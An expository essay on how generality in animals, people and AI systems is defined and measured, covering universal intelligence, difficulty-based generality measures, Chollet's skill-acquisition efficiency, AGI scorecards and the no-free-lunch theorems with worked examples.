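# Degrees of generality in intelligent systems, and why no system performs every computational task efficiently

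## What it means for a system to be general

Generality is the variety of tasks that an animal, a person or a machine can perform, or learn to perform, with the time, memory, energy and experience available to it. Researchers in artificial intelligence have pursued it since the 1950s, and psychologists and biologists study much the same property in people and animals. The thesis discussed here is that generality comes in degrees, that no system with finite resources can be completely general, and that systems can become more general. Goertzel made a similar claim in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), arguing that arbitrarily general intelligence is probably out of reach under realistic resource limits and that real systems show varying degrees of a limited generality.

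### A chess program, a crow and a language model

Stockfish is a free program that plays only chess and chess variants. Its developers describe it as stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware, and on the best machines version 18 could search over 500 million positions per second. According to its release notes, version 19 adds up to 44 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. The developers can retrain the neural network it uses to evaluate positions, but this only makes it better at chess.

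The New Caledonian crow uses sticks to poke food out of crevices, and in captivity it can handle harder versions of this task. In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) gave seven birds six tasks that called for up to three different tools in sequence. In *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types*, Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues (2011) floated food out of reach in a tube of water and supplied stones. The crows did not drop the stones in spontaneously, but they soon learned to, and they also learned to choose objects that worked. Young crows take a year or longer to match adults at cutting stepped tools from pandanus leaves, according to *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, a review of animal tool use. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* notes that it remains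 uncertain whether the birds have any special ability beyond tool use.

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A single model can summarise a report, translate it and write computer code. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of such systems as "jagged" because leading systems reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture.

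Chess shows how uneven language models' abilities are. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that picked its moves at random. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) ranked more than 50 models using games against a random opponent. Developers have released stronger models since, so these scores date quickly. A given model's score can also improve with training. In *ChessArena*, a small model, Qwen3-8B, came close to much larger ones after further training on chess.

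### Tasks, capability, generality and adaptability

A *task* is a kind of problem together with a way to score attempts at it, such as winning a game, getting food out of a tube or cutting a report to a page. Chess can count as one task or, if its openings and endgames are counted separately, as hundreds, which makes Stockfish look broad. A claim about breadth therefore needs a list of tasks and a weight for each, since some tasks come up more often or matter more than others. The list with its weights is a *task distribution*. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) write it as a set of tasks *T* with a probability measure *Q*, and give model *M* a score *f*<sub>M</sub>(*t*) between 0 and 1 on each task *t*. The model's expected performance is the average of those scores, weighted by *Q*.

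Suppose a specialist scores 1 on chess and 0 on three other tasks, while a generalist scores 0.25 on all four. If the tasks have equal weight, both systems average 0.25. If chess gets 70% of the weight and neither system changes, the specialist's average rises to 0.7 while the generalist's stays at 0.25.

The equal averages in the first case also obscure the difference between capability and generality. *Capability* is how difficult the tasks are that a system can perform, whatever their variety. *Generality*, in the stricter sense, is how evenly a system's competence extends over a stated range of tasks, given limited resources. Stockfish has very high capability but very little generality over any range much wider than chess. An office assistant that handled only the simplest request in every department would have little capability but high generality across the departments' work.

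Both "generality" and "capability" are used loosely. Dhar and colleagues first define generality as the average itself, but then argue that an average cannot distinguish between systems that fail in different places, and add a formal measure of spread. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found no widely accepted definition of capability in the field, and noted that what a system can do depends partly on the tools and resources available to it.

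*Adaptability* is how quickly, and with how few resources, a system learns a task it could not perform before. Some writers treat it as central to generality. Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), ranks systems by how novel a situation they can handle. The lowest level covers new examples of a familiar task, and the highest covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met. He reserves the word "generality" for a human-centred version of the highest level. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise assesses generality by how much a system learns rather than how much it knows.

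Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not even play checkers. AlphaGo played Go, but a variant of its learning algorithm later broke records in chess and excelled at Atari video games. A program trained to play Go may be as narrow as Deep Blue, even though the algorithm that trained it is much more general, so it matters whether a claim of generality is about the program or the algorithm.

Adaptability also has drawbacks. In another example from *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, Alice moves to a new town and memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies the map. Alice may well get to the hardware store faster, since Beth spends longer planning each trip, but Beth can drive anywhere and could find a way round the rush hour.

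### Universal, broad, or best at everything

People who call a system general may mean that it could in principle compute anything, that it does well over a wide but limited range of tasks, or that it beats every rival at every task. One of these claims can be true of a system while another is false, and much of the argument over generality arises because people use evidence for one to support another.

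In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. The symbol under the head and the machine's current state select a rule, which specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. As far as anyone knows, Turing machines can carry out every calculation that any computer can. Turing also proved that a single Turing machine can imitate any other by following that machine's rule table, written on its tape. This is *universal computation*, the ability to carry out any computation that any computer can, given unlimited time and memory. Apart from its finite memory, an ordinary laptop has this ability, and so does a patient person with a pencil and enough paper.

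Universality doesn't determine what a system actually does. A laptop running Stockfish is universal, but Stockfish only plays chess. In an early experiment, Friedberg represented behaviour as computer programs, which is as general a representation as there could be, and had a machine learn by making random changes to the programs and testing the results. McCarthy recalled in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* that the machine learned only how to move a single bit from one memory cell to another. Almost any behaviour was somewhere in the space of programs, but the machine had no practical way of finding it.

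Most researchers measure breadth over a limited range. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define generality as the ability to operate effectively across different roles, contexts and tasks. They object to a simple division into "narrow" and "general" systems and propose five levels instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes. A "fully general" system, at level five, can perform the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. This range is very wide, but a system could cover it and still fail at problems that no person can solve. Whether humans are themselves general depends on whether the term means breadth over a limited range or over every problem. When the AI researcher Yann LeCun denied that humans are general, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accused him of confusing "general" with "universal".

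Generality could also mean being best at everything. An online essay, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, dismisses as uninteresting the theorems that no computable intelligence does well in all environments, since doing well in almost all of them would be enough. It raises a more troubling possibility, that a generalist might always perform far worse than a specialist. If so, general systems could exist, but few people would have reason to use them. A language model that loses to an amateur-level chess program fits this pattern, but neither one game nor the theorems about all environments show that the pattern always holds.

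### What "efficient" means

Whether something computable in principle can also be computed in practice depends largely on how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the input. For a list of *n* items, a program that checks every pair for duplicates needs roughly *n*² steps. A program that checks every possible selection from the list for one whose values add up to some target needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, because each item can be either included or left out.

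| *n* | *n*² steps | 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps | Time for 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | about 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | about 40 trillion years |

Forty trillion years is nearly three thousand times the age of the universe. The *n*² method finishes the same list in a hundred-thousandth of a second. A computer a thousand times faster would let the 2<sup>*n*</sup> method handle only ten more items in the same time, whereas the *n*² method could handle a list about 32 times as long.

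A method is *efficient* if the time, memory, energy or data it needs grows slowly enough with the size of the problem to be practical. Complexity theorists, who study the resources that computations require, usually count a method as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. This criterion is rough, since a method that takes *n*<sup>100</sup> steps meets it but is useless, but it is a good guide for most methods that people run.

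Researchers disagree about whether a definition of intelligence should include resource limits. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, called the addition of such limits "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that a rat with human-level abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. The online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* replies that every real system has finite hardware and must meet goals that arrive at unforeseen times, and that a system with limited resources does not necessarily come to resemble the unlimited ideal as its resources grow. The rat example is a fair objection to rating a system as more intelligent because it uses fewer resources. It is not an objection to including limits in a definition of generality, which concerns how many kinds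 of task a system can perform with given resources. Without such limits, any universal computer, including a laptop that runs Stockfish, would count as able to perform every computable task.

### The General Problem Solver and McCarthy's complaint

The first famous attempt to build a general system was the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began in 1957. It worked on problems that a programmer could express as objects and operators that turn one object into another. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are moves; in logic, they are formulas and rules of inference. Newell, Shaw and Simon, in *Computers and Automation* (1959), explained the main method, means–ends analysis, with the example of a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance, and a car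 changes distance. The car needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and he can reach the shop by telephone. GPS applied the same method to formulas by comparing the current object with the desired one, picking out the most important difference, and trying to apply an operator that affects differences of that kind. If the operator could not be applied, GPS set a new goal of making it applicable.

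Newell, Shaw and Simon called their program general because it separated method from subject matter, so the same heuristics could work on both logic and trigonometry. But people had to supply the subject matter, so much of the adaptability came from the programmers. For symbolic logic, they had to provide twelve operators, six types of difference, a ranking of the differences, and a table showing which operators affect which differences.

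John McCarthy, a founder of the field, gave his Turing Award lecture on generality. His draft, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1971), called for an artificial intelligence that could tackle "any problem doable by a human". He never published the lecture, and when he returned to the topic in 1986, he found the problem almost as unsolved as before. A small addition to the idea behind a program still often required a complete rewrite. McCarthy thought GPS had failed as a general problem solver because problems do not in general come as expressions to transform, and because rules for transforming expressions cannot easily hold most of the knowledge that problem solving needs. He did credit it as the first system to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from the domain. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits the project with helping to make general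 intelligence a goal of AI research.

McCarthy's own remedy was a database of common-sense facts, written in formal logic, that any program could consult. He acknowledged that the more a language can express, the more complex the programs that reason in it have to be. For example, a program in Prolog, a restricted logical language, could sterilise a can only by killing each bacterium individually. To work out that heating the sealed can kills all of them at once, a program must reason about every bacterium in it without listing them. General-purpose theorem provers could do this, but they had made programs run too slowly.

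### How a neural network learns

Today's language models get their breadth from training rather than from a database written by hand. A neural network is, in effect, a very long formula containing adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Most of these are weights, which set how strongly one simple processing unit influences another. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer transforms the output of the one before. Bengio and colleagues explain that in an image model, the first layers might detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers might combine these into faces or objects.

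A language model's parameters start out more or less random. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training program computes an error by comparing these probabilities with the piece that actually follows. It then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have reduced the error, and nudges them all accordingly. It repeats this an enormous number of times on more text. The examples are the *training data*, and the number of arithmetic operations in the whole process is the *training compute*. According to Bengio and colleagues, this first stage involves billions or trillions of examples for leading models and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then refine the result, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer or answers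 that a program can check.

A learner always needs assumptions to generalise from data, because more than one rule fits the same data. Suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 3 have given the outputs 1, 2 and 3. The rules *y* = *x* and *y* = *x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) both fit, but for the input 4 the first gives 4 and the second gives 10. A learner that predicts 4 is relying on a preference for simple formulas. The assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one generalisation over another are its *inductive bias*. A neural network's inductive bias comes from the layout of its layers and its training procedure, and an animal's comes from evolution and earlier experience.

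The crows at the water tube seem to have a leaning towards physical causes. When Taylor and colleagues replaced the causal link between object and reward with an arbitrary one, the birds did not learn to tell the rewarded objects from the others. The researchers concluded that the crows were not learning by association alone. A learner without this leaning might have performed the same in both versions of the task.

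## How degrees of generality are measured

A specialist and a generalist can have the same average score, so a plain average cannot measure generality. Researchers have instead tried averaging over every task that a computer could pose, sorting tasks by difficulty, scoring how quickly a system learns, and giving machines the kinds of tests that psychologists give people. With every method, someone has to decide which tasks count and by how much, and that decision can greatly change the result.

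### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they give a formula for it. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), an agent repeatedly sends an action to an environment, which returns an observation and a reward. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the rounds. If they are heavily biased, always guessing two or none may win more often, and a good agent would notice this after a while. Almost any test fits this scheme, because whoever writes the environment decides what earns a reward.

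The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

The agent π is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. μ is one environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the expected total reward of π in μ. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of it. Σ means to multiply the weight by the reward for each environment and add up the results.

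There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for every extra bit in the program that describes an environment. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An agent that follows this principle will tend to do well in the environments that carry most of the weight.

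Deep Blue scores poorly on this measure. It would earn a high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight because the rules of chess take many bits to describe, and Deep Blue would earn little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of observations, actions and the rewards that followed. It takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit simple regularities in a huge number of environments.

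Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To be certain that a program is the shortest one, you would need to know what every shorter program prints, but some of those run forever and no general method can identify them all. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only "asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. To compare systems' intelligence with their power consumption, Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, replaced the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a score between 0 and 1. This version can be calculated, but it is again a weighted average, and somebody has to choose the tasks and weights.

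### The choice of reference machine

A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. An environment that takes ten bits to describe on one universal machine may take a thousand on another, so applying the formula requires choosing a *reference machine*. *Universal Intelligence* treats the choice as minor because any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching machines never adds more to K than the length of that program.

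But K is in the exponent, so a constant that is harmless when added to K becomes an exponential factor in the weights, as Hernández-Orallo (2018) points out in *I.G*. If the translation program is 100 bits long, which is tiny for software, the switch can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Hernández-Orallo also notes that a few simple environments carry most of the total weight, so a sum that nominally covers everything may not be very diverse.

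The most damaging result comes from Leike and Hutter (2015), *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible universal intelligence because it always picks the action with the greatest expected reward across all the weighted environments. They gave a very large weight to one environment that works normally while the agent follows some fixed policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. With these weights, AIXI follows the policy, even one as foolish as pressing the same button every time, unless its expected future reward is already very low.

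An AIXI built for one reference machine can therefore score close to the minimum on another. Any policy that a computer can carry out, including the button-pressing one, can score close to the maximum on a suitably chosen machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Such machines may be contrived, and Leike and Hutter call one of their own constructions unnatural, but excluding them requires a criterion for what makes a machine natural. One proposal would admit only machines that a short program can translate to or from a standard machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that this moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to cover a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor itself. The formula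 is still useful as a statement of what an ideal measure might look like, but it does not supply a neutral scale for comparing a crow, a person and a language model.

### Success plotted against difficulty

Hernández-Orallo counts a system as fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, whether that level is high or low. Under this definition, a system with finite resources can be general, which would be impossible if generality required being good at everything.

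The measure needs a set of tasks, a record of which ones the system solved, and a difficulty for each. Difficulty can come from the task itself, such as the size of a maze or the resources that a solution requires, or from how many other people or systems fail. For each level of difficulty *h*, let ψ(*h*) be the proportion of tasks that the system solves. A graph of ψ against *h* usually falls from left to right, and the area under it is the system's *capability*, Ψ. The spread also depends on a second quantity, *m*, which is the area under the graph of *h* × ψ(*h*), so that successes on harder tasks count for more. The definitions are

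spread = √(2*m* − Ψ²), and generality = 1 / spread.

Suppose agent A solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above that, while agent B solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10 and none above that. A's graph is a rectangle 5 wide and 1 high, and B's is a rectangle 10 wide and 0.5 high. Both rectangles have an area of 5, so both agents have a capability, Ψ, of 5. For A, *m* is 5²/2, or 12.5, so 2*m* − Ψ² is 25 − 25 = 0. For B, *m* is half of 10²/2, or 25, so 2*m* − Ψ² is 50 − 25 = 25, whose square root is 5. A third agent, C, fails all the easy tasks and solves all the hard ones.

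| Agent | Tasks solved | Capability Ψ | *m* | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| B | Half at every level up to 10 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| C | None up to 5, all from 5 to 10 | 5 | 37.5 | About 7.1 | About 0.14 |

Suppose B solves every verbal task and no numerical ones. An examiner who had never thought of separating the two would still see that B fails half of the easiest tasks. Looking at results by difficulty therefore has an advantage over comparing average scores by subject, where the result depends on how the examiner divides the subjects. A's results are also easier to predict than B's, because if A can solve a task, it can solve every easier one.

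The definitions don't require a trade-off between capability and generality. An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 9 has more capability than A and the same spread of zero.

In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and four colleagues applied these measures to results from people, animals and machines. To compare tests with different scales of difficulty, they normalised generality so that A's pattern scores +1, B's scores 0 and C's scores −1. On 23 mazes, 496 people averaged 0.31, and about 13% scored below zero because they did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. On a test that involved continuing series of letters, 48 people averaged 0.45. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions reached high capability on the same test but were less general than most of the people, because they could solve some difficult series of that type but not simple series of other types.

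Ten rats had to distinguish a new smell from up to 72 they had smelled before. For most of the rats, the number of smells they had to remember was a poor predictor of success. In a test of recognising distorted pictures, people had the highest capability and generality, and a neural network came second on both. People and macaques always scored above 60% on the easiest pictures, but none of the six network designs did so consistently. The small range of difficulty and the use of group rather than individual data weaken this comparison.

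The team found little sign that more capable individuals are less general. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.03 for the mazes and 0.36 for the people who took the letter test. The one clear exception came from 419 programs that classified iris flowers, and it appeared under only one of the two difficulty measures the team tried.

The method's main weakness is that its results depend on the scale of difficulty, as the flower example shows. Suppose someone squares every difficulty, so that 5 becomes 25 and 10 becomes 100. The order of the tasks and the answers stay the same, but A's capability is now 25 and B's is 50, although the two were equal on the old scale. One can defend a scale if its units mean something, such as steps of computation, but many tests have no such unit.

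This measure also depends on the choice of tasks. If every task is a chess puzzle, a chess engine that solves all of them up to a high level of difficulty has infinite generality. Hernández-Orallo recognises that a system can be general within a test and highly specialised relative to everything outside it.

### How quickly a system learns

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child, who adapts quickly but cannot yet do much, is as intelligent as an adult. They trace disagreement over this question to how much time an agent gets to learn. An agent might have to perform well immediately, after a short period of learning, or only eventually.

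Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a stated scope of tasks. The measure takes into account the system's priors (what is built in at the start), its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from what it has already met. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) expresses the idea as the speed at which a system acquires skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needed to acquire them.

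If two programs reached the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million, they would score equally on a test of skill. On Chollet's measure, the first would score much higher, unless its programmer had already supplied the strategy. Chollet controls for both experience and built-in knowledge because a developer with unlimited data, or unlimited time to write rules, could build a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but barely generalises.

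In the terms used here, this measures adaptability rather than generality, although the two are related, since a system that learns efficiently can extend its range more easily. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) praises the definition but questions whether it covers everything people mean by intelligence. That doubt seems right, because a doctor's existing knowledge is valuable to a patient even if somebody else could have learned it faster.

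The denominator is hard to estimate because it depends on how much evolution built into a crow, or how much a language model already knows about a puzzle after training on a large part of the internet. Chollet's formal version expresses these quantities in terms of program length, which brings back the difficulties of Kolmogorov complexity. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, calls both Chollet's measure and Legg and Hutter's "highly subjective" for this reason. Software acts only through hardware in an environment, and changing either can make a successful program fail.

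The ratio could include other resources. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which covers living things as well as machines, divides the gain in competence by the sum of terms for the data, energy, development and time used, then multiplies the result by a term for how well the system sustains itself while it learns. This measure accounts for a learner's resources more fully, but adding joules to hours requires a conversion rate, and a different rate could change which learner ranks highest.

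Chollet tests for adaptability with ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks meant to be easy for people and resistant to memorisation and brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several families of definition of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that matches people across a very wide range of mental tasks. It credits the family that includes Chollet's definition with a standard that developers cannot easily meet just by adding training data, but warns that such a benchmark may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Chollet's definition can apply to any scope of tasks, but an ARC-AGI score is direct evidence only about the range of tasks that ARC-AGI covers.

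### Levels and scorecards

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses a short scale of named levels to compare systems' performance with that of people. "Emerging" systems match or slightly exceed an unskilled person, "competent" ones reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" ones the 90th and "virtuoso" ones the 99th, while "superhuman" systems outperform everyone. The scale has several levels of performance but only two of breadth, narrow and general. It classes Stockfish as a superhuman narrow system and the ChatGPT of 2023 as an emerging general one.

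Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade breadth itself on five levels, which makes their scale better for tracking gradual change. However, the levels only rank systems, so a step from level two to three need not represent the same gain in breadth as a step from three to four. Two systems with quite different gaps in their abilities can also share a level.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed measure, a scorecard of ten domains that each count for 10% of the total. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The abilities it lists come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which abilities correlate in people's test results.

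| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

OpenAI's GPT-5 has full marks for reading, writing and mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. The last column describes 2025, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still takes its scores for a frontier model from this table. The framework is a list of tasks rather than an automatic test, so anyone can check a system by hand and use better tests as they appear, but different examiners may reach slightly different scores.

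The total is an arithmetic mean of the domain scores, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes, so it doesn't show how uneven they are. A system with 57% in every domain would get the same total as GPT-5 despite being much more even. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% for speed and zero for memory storage. Its speed would add nine points to its total, but Reynolds doubts that a system which cannot retain anything new between sessions is generally intelligent. Multiplying the domain scores instead of adding them would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero, because each scores zero in at least one domain. The ten separate scores are more informative than any single number made from them.

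Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical abilities such as motor skills and touch off their list because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives sensory and motor skill half of the total weight, citing evidence that the body is central to human thought. On that scale, a system with perfect marks in all four cognitive domains and none for sensorimotor skill would score 0.5.

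### Whether any measure can avoid choosing tasks

Majumdar (2026) turns this dependence into a general objection in *The Relativity of AGI*, arguing that a claim of generality has no definite meaning until it specifies a family of tasks, a probability for each, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computation, memory, time and practice. Calling a system "human-level" specifies none of these, because people differ and are adapted to a limited set of tasks. No system can be "able to solve any problem" if the problems include ones that no algorithm can solve. If the claim excludes those problems, the interesting part is which problems it excludes.

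Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can stop a system from counting as general. Suppose a system must pass 95% of tasks, weighted by how often they occur, and it passes exactly 95%. If one percentage point of the weight moves from tasks it passes to tasks it fails, it no longer meets the standard. This is a good reason to distrust any sharp line between general and not general. It is a much weaker objection to a graded measure, on which the system's score only falls from 95% to 94%.

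Larger changes in the weights do change the scores substantially. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% of Hendrycks and colleagues' total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 44%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 21%. If storage did not count at all, they would score about 63% and 30%. So it makes little sense to say that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to general intelligence without saying whose list of domains and weights the figure is based on.

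However, GPT-5 comes out ahead every time. It scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains and higher in seven, so no weighting of these domains could put GPT-4 ahead. Bennett defines adaptability with a similar comparison, in which one system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes and some more. These comparisons need a list of tasks but no weights, and they become more convincing as the list grows.

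They also leave many pairs of systems unranked. Stockfish is better than a language model at chess but worse at summarising a report, so neither is ahead on every task. To say which is more general, one has to count or weigh the tasks, and for most purposes that is not hard to defend. The language model is far ahead in breadth on any list that resembles office work, school subjects or daily life, and the ranking would change only on a list made up almost entirely of chess.

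Hernández-Orallo suggests some ways to reduce the dependence further. One is to sort tasks by difficulty before weighting them. Changing the reference machine then shifts difficulties by at most a fixed amount, whereas in Legg and Hutter's formula it can multiply an environment's weight by an enormous factor. The shift matters less for more capable systems, because it is small compared with the range of difficulties they can handle. Another way is to use test equipment or materials that are new to every subject, as researchers on animal and human intelligence often do. These methods make comparisons fairer, but they still require someone to choose the tasks.

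Giving every possible task the same weight is also a choice, and an unhelpful one, because all learning methods then perform equally well on average.

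## The no-free-lunch theorems

A *no-free-lunch theorem* states that all search or learning methods perform equally when averaged uniformly over all possible problems. David Wolpert published such theorems about learning from examples in 1996, and he and William Macready published one about search in 1997. The theorems establish something narrower than people often claim when they cite them as proof that general intelligence is impossible, or that every general method must lose to a specialised one. A very small example shows what they do establish.

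### The theorem for search

In this setting, a search problem is an unknown function that assigns a value to each candidate solution. For example, the candidates might be routes for a delivery van, and the values their lengths. A search method evaluates one candidate at a time and chooses the next using only the values it has already found.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that for any two search methods *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>,

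Σ<sub>f</sub> P(*d*<sub>m</sub> | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>1</sub>) = Σ<sub>f</sub> P(*d*<sub>m</sub> | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>2</sub>)

Let *X* be the finite set of candidates, or points, and *Y* the finite set of possible values. A function *f* assigns one value in *Y* to every point in *X*, and the sum Σ<sub>f</sub> covers all |*Y*|<sup>|*X*|</sup> such functions, where |*X*| is the number of points and |*Y*| the number of values. The number of different points that the method has evaluated is *m*, and *d*<sub>m</sub> is a list of *m* values in the order the method found them. P(*d*<sub>m</sub> | *f*, *m*, *a*) is the probability that method *a* finds exactly that list in *m* evaluations of *f*. If the method involves no chance, this probability is 0 or 1, so each side of the equation is the number of functions on which the method finds the list.

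Any two methods find a given list of values on the same number of functions. They also get a given score on the same number of functions, if the score depends only on the list, as the best value found so far does. So a method that climbs towards higher values is no better on average at finding a maximum than one that heads downhill.

### Eight functions

There are 2³ = 8 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three points, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Three digits give each function's values in order, so 001 has a 0 at points 1 and 2 and a 1 at point 3. A method can evaluate two points, and it succeeds if it finds a 1.

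| Function | Non-decreasing? | Method R: points 3 and 2 | Method L: points 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| 001 | Yes | Succeeds | Fails |
| 011 | Yes | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 111 | Yes | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 010 | No | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 100 | No | Fails | Succeeds |
| 101 | No | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 110 | No | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| **Total** | | **6 of 8** | **6 of 8** |

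A method could use the first value to decide where to look next, but it would still succeed on exactly six functions. Whichever point it evaluates first, four of the eight functions have a 0 there. If it finds a 0, then whichever point it evaluates next, two of those four functions have a 0 there as well. So it finds two 0s on two functions and succeeds on the other six. Wolpert and Macready's general proof also proceeds one evaluation at a time. Whatever the method, every list of *m* values turns up on exactly |*Y*|<sup>|*X*|−*m*</sup> functions, because the values found so far give no information about the rest.

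The tie disappears on a narrower set of problems. On the four non-decreasing functions, where the values never fall from left to right, method R succeeds on three and method L on two. R does better because any of these functions that contains a 1 has one at point 3. On the other four functions, R succeeds on three and L on all four, which cancels R's lead.

Under the theorem, any two search methods have the same average score and also reach each particular score on the same number of functions. No search method is therefore more general than any other when the tasks are all possible functions, weighted equally.

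### Performance as alignment

Outside the theorem, some problems are more likely than others. Let P(*f*) be the probability that *f* is the problem a method actually faces. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, shows that the probability of getting a particular score φ is

P(φ | *a*, *m*) = Σ<sub>f</sub> P(*f*) D(*f*)

where D(*f*) is the probability that method *a* gets the score φ after *m* evaluations of *f*. This is an *inner product*, which means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The list of D(*f*) describes the method and contains nothing about the world, while the list of P(*f*) describes the world and contains nothing about the method. A method does well to the extent that the two lists are aligned, with high entries in the same places.

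In the example, let φ be success. In the order of the table, R's list is 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and L's is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. Each list contains six 1s, so if every function has probability 1/8, both methods succeed with probability 6/8. The lists differ only at 001 and 100, so R's probability of success minus L's is P(001) − P(100). The choice between R and L therefore depends only on which of these two functions is more probable.

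Wolpert and Macready apply this idea to the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They argue that years of research have produced methods aligned with the kinds of salesman problem that researchers care about, even though it is hard to write down the distribution of those problems.

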